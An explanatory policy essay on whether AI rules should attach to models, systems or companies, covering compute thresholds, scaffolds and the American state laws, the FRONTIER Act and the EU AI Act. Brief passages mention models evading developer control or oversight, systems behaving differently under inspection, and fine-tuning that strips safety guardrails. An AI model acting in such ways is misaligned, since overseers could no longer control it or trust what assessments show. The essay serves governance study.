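# Models and systems as the units of AI capability thresholds and rules

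## What a rule can apply to: a model, a system or a company

Governments and AI companies have both written rules for the most capable AI. Some are laws that require developers to report on, test or secure what they make. Others are policies that commit a company to stronger safeguards once its AI reaches some level of dangerous ability. Most of these rules apply to a *model*, which is a trained neural network. A law typically applies when training the model took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations (the *training compute*, measured in FLOP). A company's safeguard applies when the model passes a test, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

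The AI products people use, such as chatbots and programming assistants, combine one or more models with a good deal of ordinary software. These systems can often do things that the models alone cannot, so people disagree about whether the model is still the right thing for rules to apply to. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount comes from people using "model" and "system" loosely.

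### From weights to a working product

A bank might use a product that repairs software. When its programmers report a bug, the product finds the fault, writes a fix and submits it. Engineers call such a product an *agent* because it takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one.

A model consists of its weights, also called parameters, and its architecture. The weights are billions of numbers, stored in a file, that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. The architecture specifies how these numbers combine with an input to produce an output. A language model takes in text and outputs a list of probabilities for the fragment of text that comes next. It does nothing else, so it cannot open a file or run a program.

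To get a repair from the model, someone has to write a *scaffold*, the software around a model that prompts it, stores its notes, calls tools and decides what runs next. Benchmark makers often call it a "harness". The scaffold places the bug report below standing instructions, called the system prompt, and runs the model repeatedly, each time picking a likely fragment and adding it to the text. When the text contains a request in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file, the scaffold carries it out and pastes in the file's contents for the model's next run. A *tool* is any outside program or service that the model's output can trigger in this way. The repair agent has a file reader, a search function and a terminal for running tests. Its memory is a file of notes on which corrections have failed. The scaffold keeps this file because the model can take in only so much text at once,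 and feeds the relevant notes back to it.

The firm selling the agent also chooses how much *inference compute* (the computation a trained model uses when it runs) to spend on each bug. It might allow one attempt, or it might have the agent write twenty corrections and keep whichever passes the most tests. The second approach uses roughly twenty times the inference compute with the same weights, and would probably repair more bugs. The firm might then add a second model, perhaps from a different developer, to check each correction and return it with objections. Finally, an engineer at the bank approves or rejects the change.

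Everything here apart from the engineer is the *system*, meaning one or more models together with the software, tools, data and settings through which they act. It is less clear whether the engineer is also part of it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the OECD's 2019 framework, the source of many legal definitions, allowed humans to serve as a system's sensors and actuators. On that reading, a credit-scoring program and the bank staff who approve the loan form one system. It is simpler to treat the engineer as the system's operator, though removing her changes what the product can do unsupervised.

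Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and 43 of "AI model". Their own definition of a model is narrow and fairly easy to apply. It covers the system's trained parameters and the architecture, which the parameters need to compute anything. The system prompt is therefore outside the model, as is any database an agent consults, and the agent itself always counts as a system.

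Nobody can test a model on its own, because a tester has to choose at least a prompt, a way of picking text from the model's output probabilities and a point at which to stop. Every "model score" is therefore the score of a small system. A model's ability at a task is something like the highest score that any system built on it could reach, but testers only ever try a few of those systems. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call this maximum an increasingly elusive target. They report that developers are turning to the more modest question of how much ability an actor with given resources could draw out of the model in a given time.

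### Trigger, object of assessment and duty-bearer

A rule about the repair agent must specify what fact makes the rule apply (the *trigger*), what someone must test or inspect once it applies (the *object of assessment*), and which person or company must comply (the *duty-bearer*).

A model can trigger a law that requires tests of a system and places duties on a company. Suppose that one company trained the model, a second built the agent on it, and the bank runs the agent on its own code. A law could take effect because the model's training took more than 10^26 FLOP. It could require tests of the agent as customers will run it, with the terminal and the twenty attempts, for its ability to break into other people's computers. It could also bind the company that trained the model, with duties that reach well beyond that model, such as vetting staff. With the same trigger, the law could instead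 bind the firm that wrote the scaffold, on the ground that this firm is best placed to change it.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer that a company's spending trigger the law, but they allow that a statute could combine a model-based trigger with requirements covering all of a company's risky activities.

The trigger and the object of assessment are worth keeping separate because they serve different purposes. A trigger should be easy to check and hard to dispute. Training compute works well as a trigger partly because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a developer can estimate it before training begins and so learn early whether a law will apply. It is a much worse measure of danger, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. This weakness matters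 much less if the number only selects products for examination than if it is meant to determine how dangerous they are, though a poor trigger may still miss the dangerous ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that using dangerous capability itself as the trigger would reward developers for not testing, since a company that never runs the test never learns that the law applies to it.

Several parties share control of an AI system, which makes it hard to decide who should bear the duties a rule imposes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it for others or builds it into a product, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold for it. A criminal case in Shanghai depended on this division. Two people had built AlienChat, a companion app, on another company's language model, and the app produced sexually explicit text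 in large quantities. According to Sun and colleagues, the makers argued that the model already had this ability and that their app merely exposed it. The court convicted them in September 2025, focusing on how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. They have appealed.

Because there are three choices to make, "model-level" is ambiguous, and the literature uses it and similar terms for different things. Goemans and colleagues define model-level governance as measures informed by a model's capability profile, which covers dangerous-capability tests and the safeguards that follow from them, so they are mostly concerned with what is assessed. Ansari objects that present rules take the trained model as their unit, which is mainly a criticism of triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize model-based triggers and, separately, requirements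 that concern only models. A reader could accept any one of these criticisms and reject the others. For example, someone could consistently defend training compute as a trigger and insist that testers examine whole systems.

From here on, "model-based" describes a trigger and "model-level" describes an assessment, except where a named author uses the term more broadly. The American laws mainly raise the question of what triggers a rule, while developers' safety frameworks mainly raise the question of what is assessed. The EU AI Act, which places separate duties on providers of models and providers of systems, raises all three questions.

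### Four changes to the same agent

Because products change constantly, a rule that applies to "a model" or "a system" needs a way to determine when there is a new one. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) distinguishes the question of whether an updated system is still the one that passed its assessment from the question of whether two versions on sale together count as one system, so that evidence about either holds for both. He discusses EU rules for "high-risk" systems, those for sensitive uses such as hospital triage, which require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to Ferrario, a system remains the same while it keeps its function, the requirements that define its proper working, and the degree to which it meets them.

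Suppose the firm first *fine-tunes* the repair agent's model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here the bank's past repairs. This changes the weights, so the model has changed. By Sun and colleagues' test, the model also changes if the firm leaves the original weights alone and attaches a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. They leave open whether the result is a new model or a new version of the old one. Legislators have tended to decide this by the amount of computation used. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model too if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Sun and colleagues doubt that computation is a good measure of how much a model has changed, because light fine-tuning can get round its safety guardrails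 while far more extensive training may alter its behaviour less. If an afternoon of fine-tuning stopped the agent from refusing to write attack code, it would still use far less computation than the Californian threshold.

Next the firm raises the time limit from ten minutes to ten hours. The weights don't change, so the model is the same. The system differs in one setting, and whether that makes it a different system seems to depend on why one is asking. In one of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers two border-control systems that are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. The authorities call them the same system because passengers have to queue anyway, and the vendor disagrees. To the bank, an agent that can run for ten hours is likewise the same product, but to someone worried about break-ins it could be a different one. *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*,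 by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, gives a real case. When OpenAI announced its model o3, it published separate results for different amounts of inference compute. The low-compute and high-compute versions performed differently, though they used the same underlying model. OpenAI later built o3 into an agent, Deep Research. Brundage writes that if the company one day offered a "Deep Research Max" with far more computation, whether to call it the same system would be arbitrary.

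Suppose the agent is next given a debugger. The model is again unchanged. The system has changed under this section's definition, which includes tools, but Sun and colleagues list this question as unresolved. One difficulty is that the agent may call a service that someone else owns and changes without notice. Another is that counting every added tool as a new system would give assessors too many trivial cases. Goemans and colleagues hold that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do, and that standard tools and prompts do not change the safety judgement about the model. A minority of systems do extend what AI can do. Their example is Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. A written description of a system's added tools may not show which kind of system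 it is.

The last change is a different safety filter, a program that screens what goes into the model or comes out. A filter that works by fixed rules leaves the model unchanged. A trained classifier has its own parameters, and Sun and colleagues answer only "yes in some cases" in their table on whether it belongs to a model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have the same underlying model, but, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is therefore a product that contains two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of a single model. A rule triggered by training compute must treat Fable and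 Mythos alike, but an assessment of systems must distinguish them, because a tester who asked Fable 5 about cyberattacks would partly be grading Opus 4.8.

### From models to systems to organisations

Brundage recalls that people first spoke of AI models and then moved to "systems", because a product like ChatGPT also has filters, tools and controls on who may use it and how much. He thinks this was a good change, particularly once the amount of inference compute began to matter so much, but that the importance of systems can be overstated. The titles of developers' safety documents then changed too, according to Sun and colleagues. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document describes product-level safety filtering.

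Brundage wants to go further and apply rules to organisations, partly because some risks don't come from any one system. Whether thieves can steal a model's weights depends on how the company patches its software and what it lets staff do on their own phones, and a company may run a powerful model internally that it never sells. He also describes a "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose engines behaved differently under emissions tests. If a company has reason to deceive, an inspector who sees only the system cannot know that it is the real one. Finally, he argues that "system" has become too vague to be of much use, whereas a company is a legal entity with a headquarters and a mailing address.

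That last argument is strongest on who should bear the duty, since a court can fine a company but not a configuration. It is much weaker on what should be assessed, because finding out whether an AI can break into a bank still requires running a particular system against a particular target. Brundage accepts that assessors will go on examining systems as part of judging the organisation. Assessors would also have to decide which organisation to judge. The repair agent involves three companies, and an inspector who knew everything about the safety practices of the one that trained the model would know very little about the scaffold that another firm wrote.

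## Training compute as a trigger, and the American laws built on it

Three American states have laws for the most capable AI. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act in the same year and rewrote it in 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315. A federal bill with much of the same wording, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. All four apply only to a company that has trained, or has begun to train, one model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that keeps every model under that figure has no duties under these laws, regardless of what it builds with those models.

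The trigger is crude, but a developer needs very little information to work it out in advance.

### Estimating the computation

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, usually a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how the parameter should change takes about 4 more. The formula suits *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these the estimate should include only the parameters in use.

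Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on the same data takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both.

A developer can check the figure against its hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. A training run of that size is always deliberate and is hard to do cheaply.

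Suppose a company trains forty of the 30-billion-parameter models separately, each for a different kind of work, and connects them in one system. Their training takes 1.08 × 10^26 operations in total, more than the American threshold. The American laws still cover none of them, because each law's threshold applies to the computation used for a single model. Exceeding the threshold in total doesn't show that such a system would be dangerous. Forty models trained on similar text would mostly learn the same things, so there is no reason to expect them to match one model trained with the combined computation.

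The computation used to run a model doesn't count toward the threshold either. A dense model uses about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so after about 45 trillion tokens, running the 30-billion-parameter model will have taken as much computation as training it. The model's training-compute count is the same whether those tokens are used for 45 billion short conversations or for a much smaller number of very long attempts to break into a bank's computers.

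### The case for the trigger

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined the models it covered in two ways. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the first definition was broad and called for judgement: it covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second, which a developer could apply with a simple calculation, was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold for biology, which none of the state laws kept, allowed for the possibility that a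 small model might be dangerous in one field.

The AI policy newsletter Transformer published *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* in late 2024, when thresholds were losing support. The article argues for using a threshold to catch dangerous abilities that no model yet has but a future one might, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most computation, so the next dangerous ability would probably appear first in a model trained with more computation than any before it. The article therefore argues that a government should test every model above some threshold, and restrict a model only if the tests find a dangerous ability. If they find none at one level, the threshold can go up.

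Much of the argument for a compute threshold is about cost. Without one, a government that wanted to find dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which large companies could afford but startups could not. The government would also pay for thousands of tests on models nobody had reason to worry about. Transformer considers other filters, including the number of users and money spent, and finds that they track ability less well. Several are also known only after release, when it is too late to prevent harm.

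The Institute for Law & AI adds that training compute is a better technical measure than parameter count or the size of the training data, because it tracks performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate. Transformer argues that a company trying to hide its training would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of being caught. This seems right for a single enormous training run, but it doesn't apply to a developer who honestly stays below the threshold.

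### The case against it

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She considers the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and quick to change. Newer small models regularly outperform older large ones because developers use better data and training methods. Techniques applied after the main training run, or while the model is in use, improve its abilities with very little extra compute. She also thinks people overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She prefers thresholds that change as the field does, and would treat compute as one of several measures of risk.

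Hooker's point about prediction is a weaker objection than it first appears. Someone who uses the threshold as a filter doesn't need to know which abilities will appear above it, since testing is supposed to reveal them. They do need to know that nothing dangerous is happening below it, which makes her first argument a real problem. If developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation every year, an ability that first appears above the threshold will later appear below it, in models that nobody has to test. Transformer openly sets this question aside and discusses only how to catch a danger when it first appears. Hooker and the defenders of thresholds therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because a fixed threshold may work quite well for detecting a new danger but badly for keeping track of it as the computation required falls.

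The Institute for Law & AI has a related concern that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, written before the state laws passed, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examined what this could mean for training compute under the American executive order and the EU AI Act. They described four general ways to get a more capable model without a correspondingly large training run. A developer can fine-tune an existing model. It can use one model to help train another, for instance by *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. It can expand a trained model into a bigger one instead of starting from scratch. Or it can use more computation when the model runs.

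Developers use all four practices to save money or improve products, so using them doesn't imply bad faith. Whether the practices are loopholes depends on the rules for counting compute, and the rules in the American statutes differ from those in the executive order.

### SB 1047, the Californian bill that failed

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have done much more than the later laws, including requiring developers to adopt safety protocols before training began. It matters here because its drafters tried two things that the drafters of the later laws dropped.

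The first was a way to keep the threshold up to date. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computation that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that line. An efficient model trained in 2028 could therefore have fallen under the bill with far less computation. Transformer defends such clauses but admits that they are a fudge, since a developer has to guess how its model will compare before training it.

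After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced this clause with a cost test. To be covered, a model then had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the old clause would have widened the bill's coverage as efficiency improved, while the cost test would have narrowed it as computation became cheaper. A state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the cost figure.

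The second idea was the "covered model derivative". According to the law firm Pillsbury, this term included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a fine-tuned copy, a copy with other changes made after training, and a copy combined with other software. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, describes the last item the same way. According to the summary at the head of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the bill would have restricted how a developer could use or release a covered model or a derivative of one where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

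The bank's repair agent from the previous section combines a copy of a model with other software, so it would have been a derivative if that model was a covered one. The model's developer would then have had to consider such agents before releasing the model. This is the closest an American law of this type has come to naming an assembled system, but coverage still depended on the model. The same agent built on forty small models would not have been a derivative, and the Senate's performance clause would not have covered it either, because that clause also concerned the training of one model.

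Newsom objected to the bill partly because of its trigger. Transformer quotes him asking whether a threshold should rest on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". A year later he signed a law with a threshold based on computation.

### What the three state laws count

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template, and their central definitions match almost word for word. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's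 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its main duties begin a year later. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026) discusses only these three states.

The amendment changed New York's trigger as well as its duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original act, like the final SB 1047, required both training costs above $100 million and 10^26 operations. The amended act uses California's definition and has no cost test.

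Under that definition, a "foundation model" is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output, and made adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Under the text of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words.

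The laws count computing used for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Most of the computation may go on producing the attempts, which means running the model. The laws don't address this directly, but it seems natural to read it as computing for reinforcement learning. Running a model would then add to the total during training but not afterwards. The 400-billion-parameter model above, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would become a frontier model if its developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Counting this computing partly addresses the worry that reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, would fall below the threshold.

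A plain reading of the definition gives different answers for the four routes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

| Route | Effect on the total under the three state laws |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Adds to the computation of the original run |
| Distillation into a new, smaller model | Counts the new model's own training, but apparently not the training of the larger one |
| Expanding a trained model into a bigger one | Probably adds to the original run, as a "material modification" |
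| More computation when the model runs | Adds nothing |

The entry for distillation is the least certain because none of the three laws mentions it. A developer that trains a new model from scratch on a larger model's outputs hasn't modified an earlier foundation model in any ordinary sense, so the computation used to train the larger model isn't counted. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, but the amendment removed that clause along with the rest of the old definition.

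Fine-tuning raises a different problem when two companies are involved. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But in California and New York, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model and has themselves used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the specification. Neither company has done that. Read literally, the two laws allow a frontier model to have no frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for it. Illinois's shorter definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which leaves more room to treat the second company as the developer. A regulator in California or New York might also be able to treat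 one of the companies as the developer, but would have to argue for a less literal reading.

### Where revenue enters

A frontier developer of any size must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. It must also report serious safety incidents, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

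The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capability, tests against them, secures its model weights and responds to incidents, and when it brings in outsiders. New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones also apply only to large developers.

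So the duties under these laws already depend on the company as well as the model, but revenue matters only after a model has crossed the compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue that operates the forty-model system has no duties under the three laws unless it has also trained a frontier model. A laboratory with no product to sell could train the most capable model in the world on investors' money and have only the lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million.

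This arrangement follows from the purpose California's legislature stated in the opening of SB 53, which was to watch the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be needed.

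### Scaffolds and other people's systems

The three laws do mention software around the model. All three define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to someone else for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software". Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which implies that such harm counts if the model did. If an outside firm put a frontier model into an agent and the agent did a billion dollars of damage in an unsupervised cyberattack, the model's developer would probably have to report an incident. California allows 15 days to report, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

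However, the firm that built the agent would have nothing to report, because it never trained a frontier model. The bank that ran the agent has no duty either. Under these laws, only the model's developer has to consider scaffolds, as something that might be added to its model.

The developer largely decides how thorough its assessment must be. Its framework must describe how it assesses whether a frontier model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The word "could" allows for testing a model inside a strong scaffold, with tools and a long running time, and a cautious company would read it that way. But the statutes don't specify the scaffold, tools or running time. A developer that tested its models with a simple prompt and a ten-minute limit would seem to comply, as long as its published framework described such tests and it carried them out.

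Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The audit examines the company and would catch one that skipped its own tests, but not necessarily one whose tests were too weak.

Product updates raise the same difficulty. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and each law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. If a developer gave its agent a debugger, or raised the agent's time limit from ten minutes to ten hours, it could reasonably argue that it had not modified the model, since the weights were the same.

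However, California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based *system* that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. This is very close to the OECD's definition of an AI system, and it would cover a scaffold containing many models as well as a single network. A regulator might use it to argue that the forty connected models are one "model" whose training took 1.08 × 10^26 operations. That argument looks weak, because the same laws refer to an "original training run", in the singular, and to weights that training adjusts, which both suggest that the drafters had a single network in mind.

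### Internal use

The state laws deal fairly directly with Brundage's case of a company that runs a powerful model internally and never sells it. A large developer must review its risk assessments before it releases a frontier model or uses one extensively inside the company. Its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks.

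These duties concern the *use* of a model, so they should extend to whatever the company's staff build around it. If a developer's engineers connect hundreds of copies of a frontier model into a research system, the risks from that system are risks from internal use. The laws therefore apply more fully to systems assembled inside a large developer than to the same systems run by a customer. This is odd if the concern is what the system can do, but less odd if the concern is who knows enough to assess it.

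The California and New York laws do not cover internal use of models below the threshold, and they do not require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to send the summaries. Neither law requires an outsider to check that the summaries are accurate, although both prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, reuses much of the states' language but changes some parts that matter for systems. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, another supporter, Scott Peters, contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026. In early September it still showed the bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, so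 the text may change.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again sets the trigger at more than 10^26 operations for one foundation model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its company tests are new and have two levels. A large frontier developer must, over the past 36 months, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a *very* large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

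The bill counts what a company spends, which brings it somewhat closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to make such spending the trigger, but a model must still cross the threshold first. The bill would also classify some companies differently from the state laws. A laboratory that had earned $60 million in three years and spent $3 billion would be large under the bill but not under SB 53. The reverse might be true of a profitable retailer that trained one frontier model for $200 million. A laboratory with no revenue would be large under neither, however much it spent, because the bill requires revenue as well as spending.

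The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed", if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. Under this definition, a developer that gave its agent a terminal or a ten-hour time limit might well have to publish a new report even though the weights had not changed. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to set criteria for deciding such cases. Of all the American texts, this one comes closest to treating changes to the system as significant, but it covers only changes the developer makes. If a customer adds the terminal, the developer has not changed how it deploys the model, and the customer is not a frontier developer.

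Very large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them continuously and report at least every six months. These assessors would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and the bill explicitly includes risks from internal use in their work. The Illinois audit checks compliance, but these assessors could also conclude that a framework was too weak even if the company had followed it. An assessor with access to the company's staff, records and systems could reasonably ask why the company had tested its models only in simple scaffolds.

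The bill deals less well with its threshold going out of date. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three criteria, while a measure of how much computation a system uses when it runs would do badly on the first, so the review may well favour the present trigger.

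The federal bill would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds by regulation, without waiting for Congress, but not lower them, although *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) calls them adjustable as technology evolves. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be able to help build a biological weapon, the Under Secretary would have no power to bring it under the act.

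## Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a law about systems, along the lines of EU product-safety rules. Lawmakers added the rules for models later in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act's treatment of a system depends mostly on the use its provider intends, while its treatment of a model depends on what the model can do.

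Under the Act, a *provider* develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. For the repair agent, the company that trained the model is the model's provider, the firm that wrote the scaffold is the system's provider, and the bank is the deployer. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on another company's model creates two distinct regulatory objects, and the two providers have different duties.

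### Systems and their intended purpose

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that runs on a machine and can work with "varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. This definition applies equally to a product with one neural network and a product with forty networks and a lot of ordinary software.

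Meeting the Act's definition of an AI system brings few duties by itself. The Act bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of harmful manipulation, and it requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Most of the other requirements apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

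The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, maintain the quality of its data, make human oversight possible, and keep the system accurate, robust and secure. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), these duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

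The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. In their survey of agents, Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent that ranks candidates as high-risk, but not a coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software. The repair agent would therefore avoid the heavier duties despite having a terminal. A second agent that the bank bought to judge loan applicants' creditworthiness would be high-risk, even if it used the same model and had fewer tools.

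Agents sold for no particular purpose are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Its intended purpose would then include those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote such uses. A firm selling an office agent "for any task" would have to meet the high-risk requirements or clearly exclude hiring, credit scoring and other high-risk uses in all its materials. Before the draft, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid high-risk status just by how it described its agent.

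The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On 30 July 2026, Mayer Brown still described them as a draft.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into various other products. Few companies could apply this definition with confidence, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile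 model qualifies even if it falls below the compute threshold.

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Much heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks.

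A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its model isn't among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission strongly advises it to include, among other information, the model's benchmark results and its "expected tool use", which may count against it. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards, such as filters, make a capable model harmless, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none.

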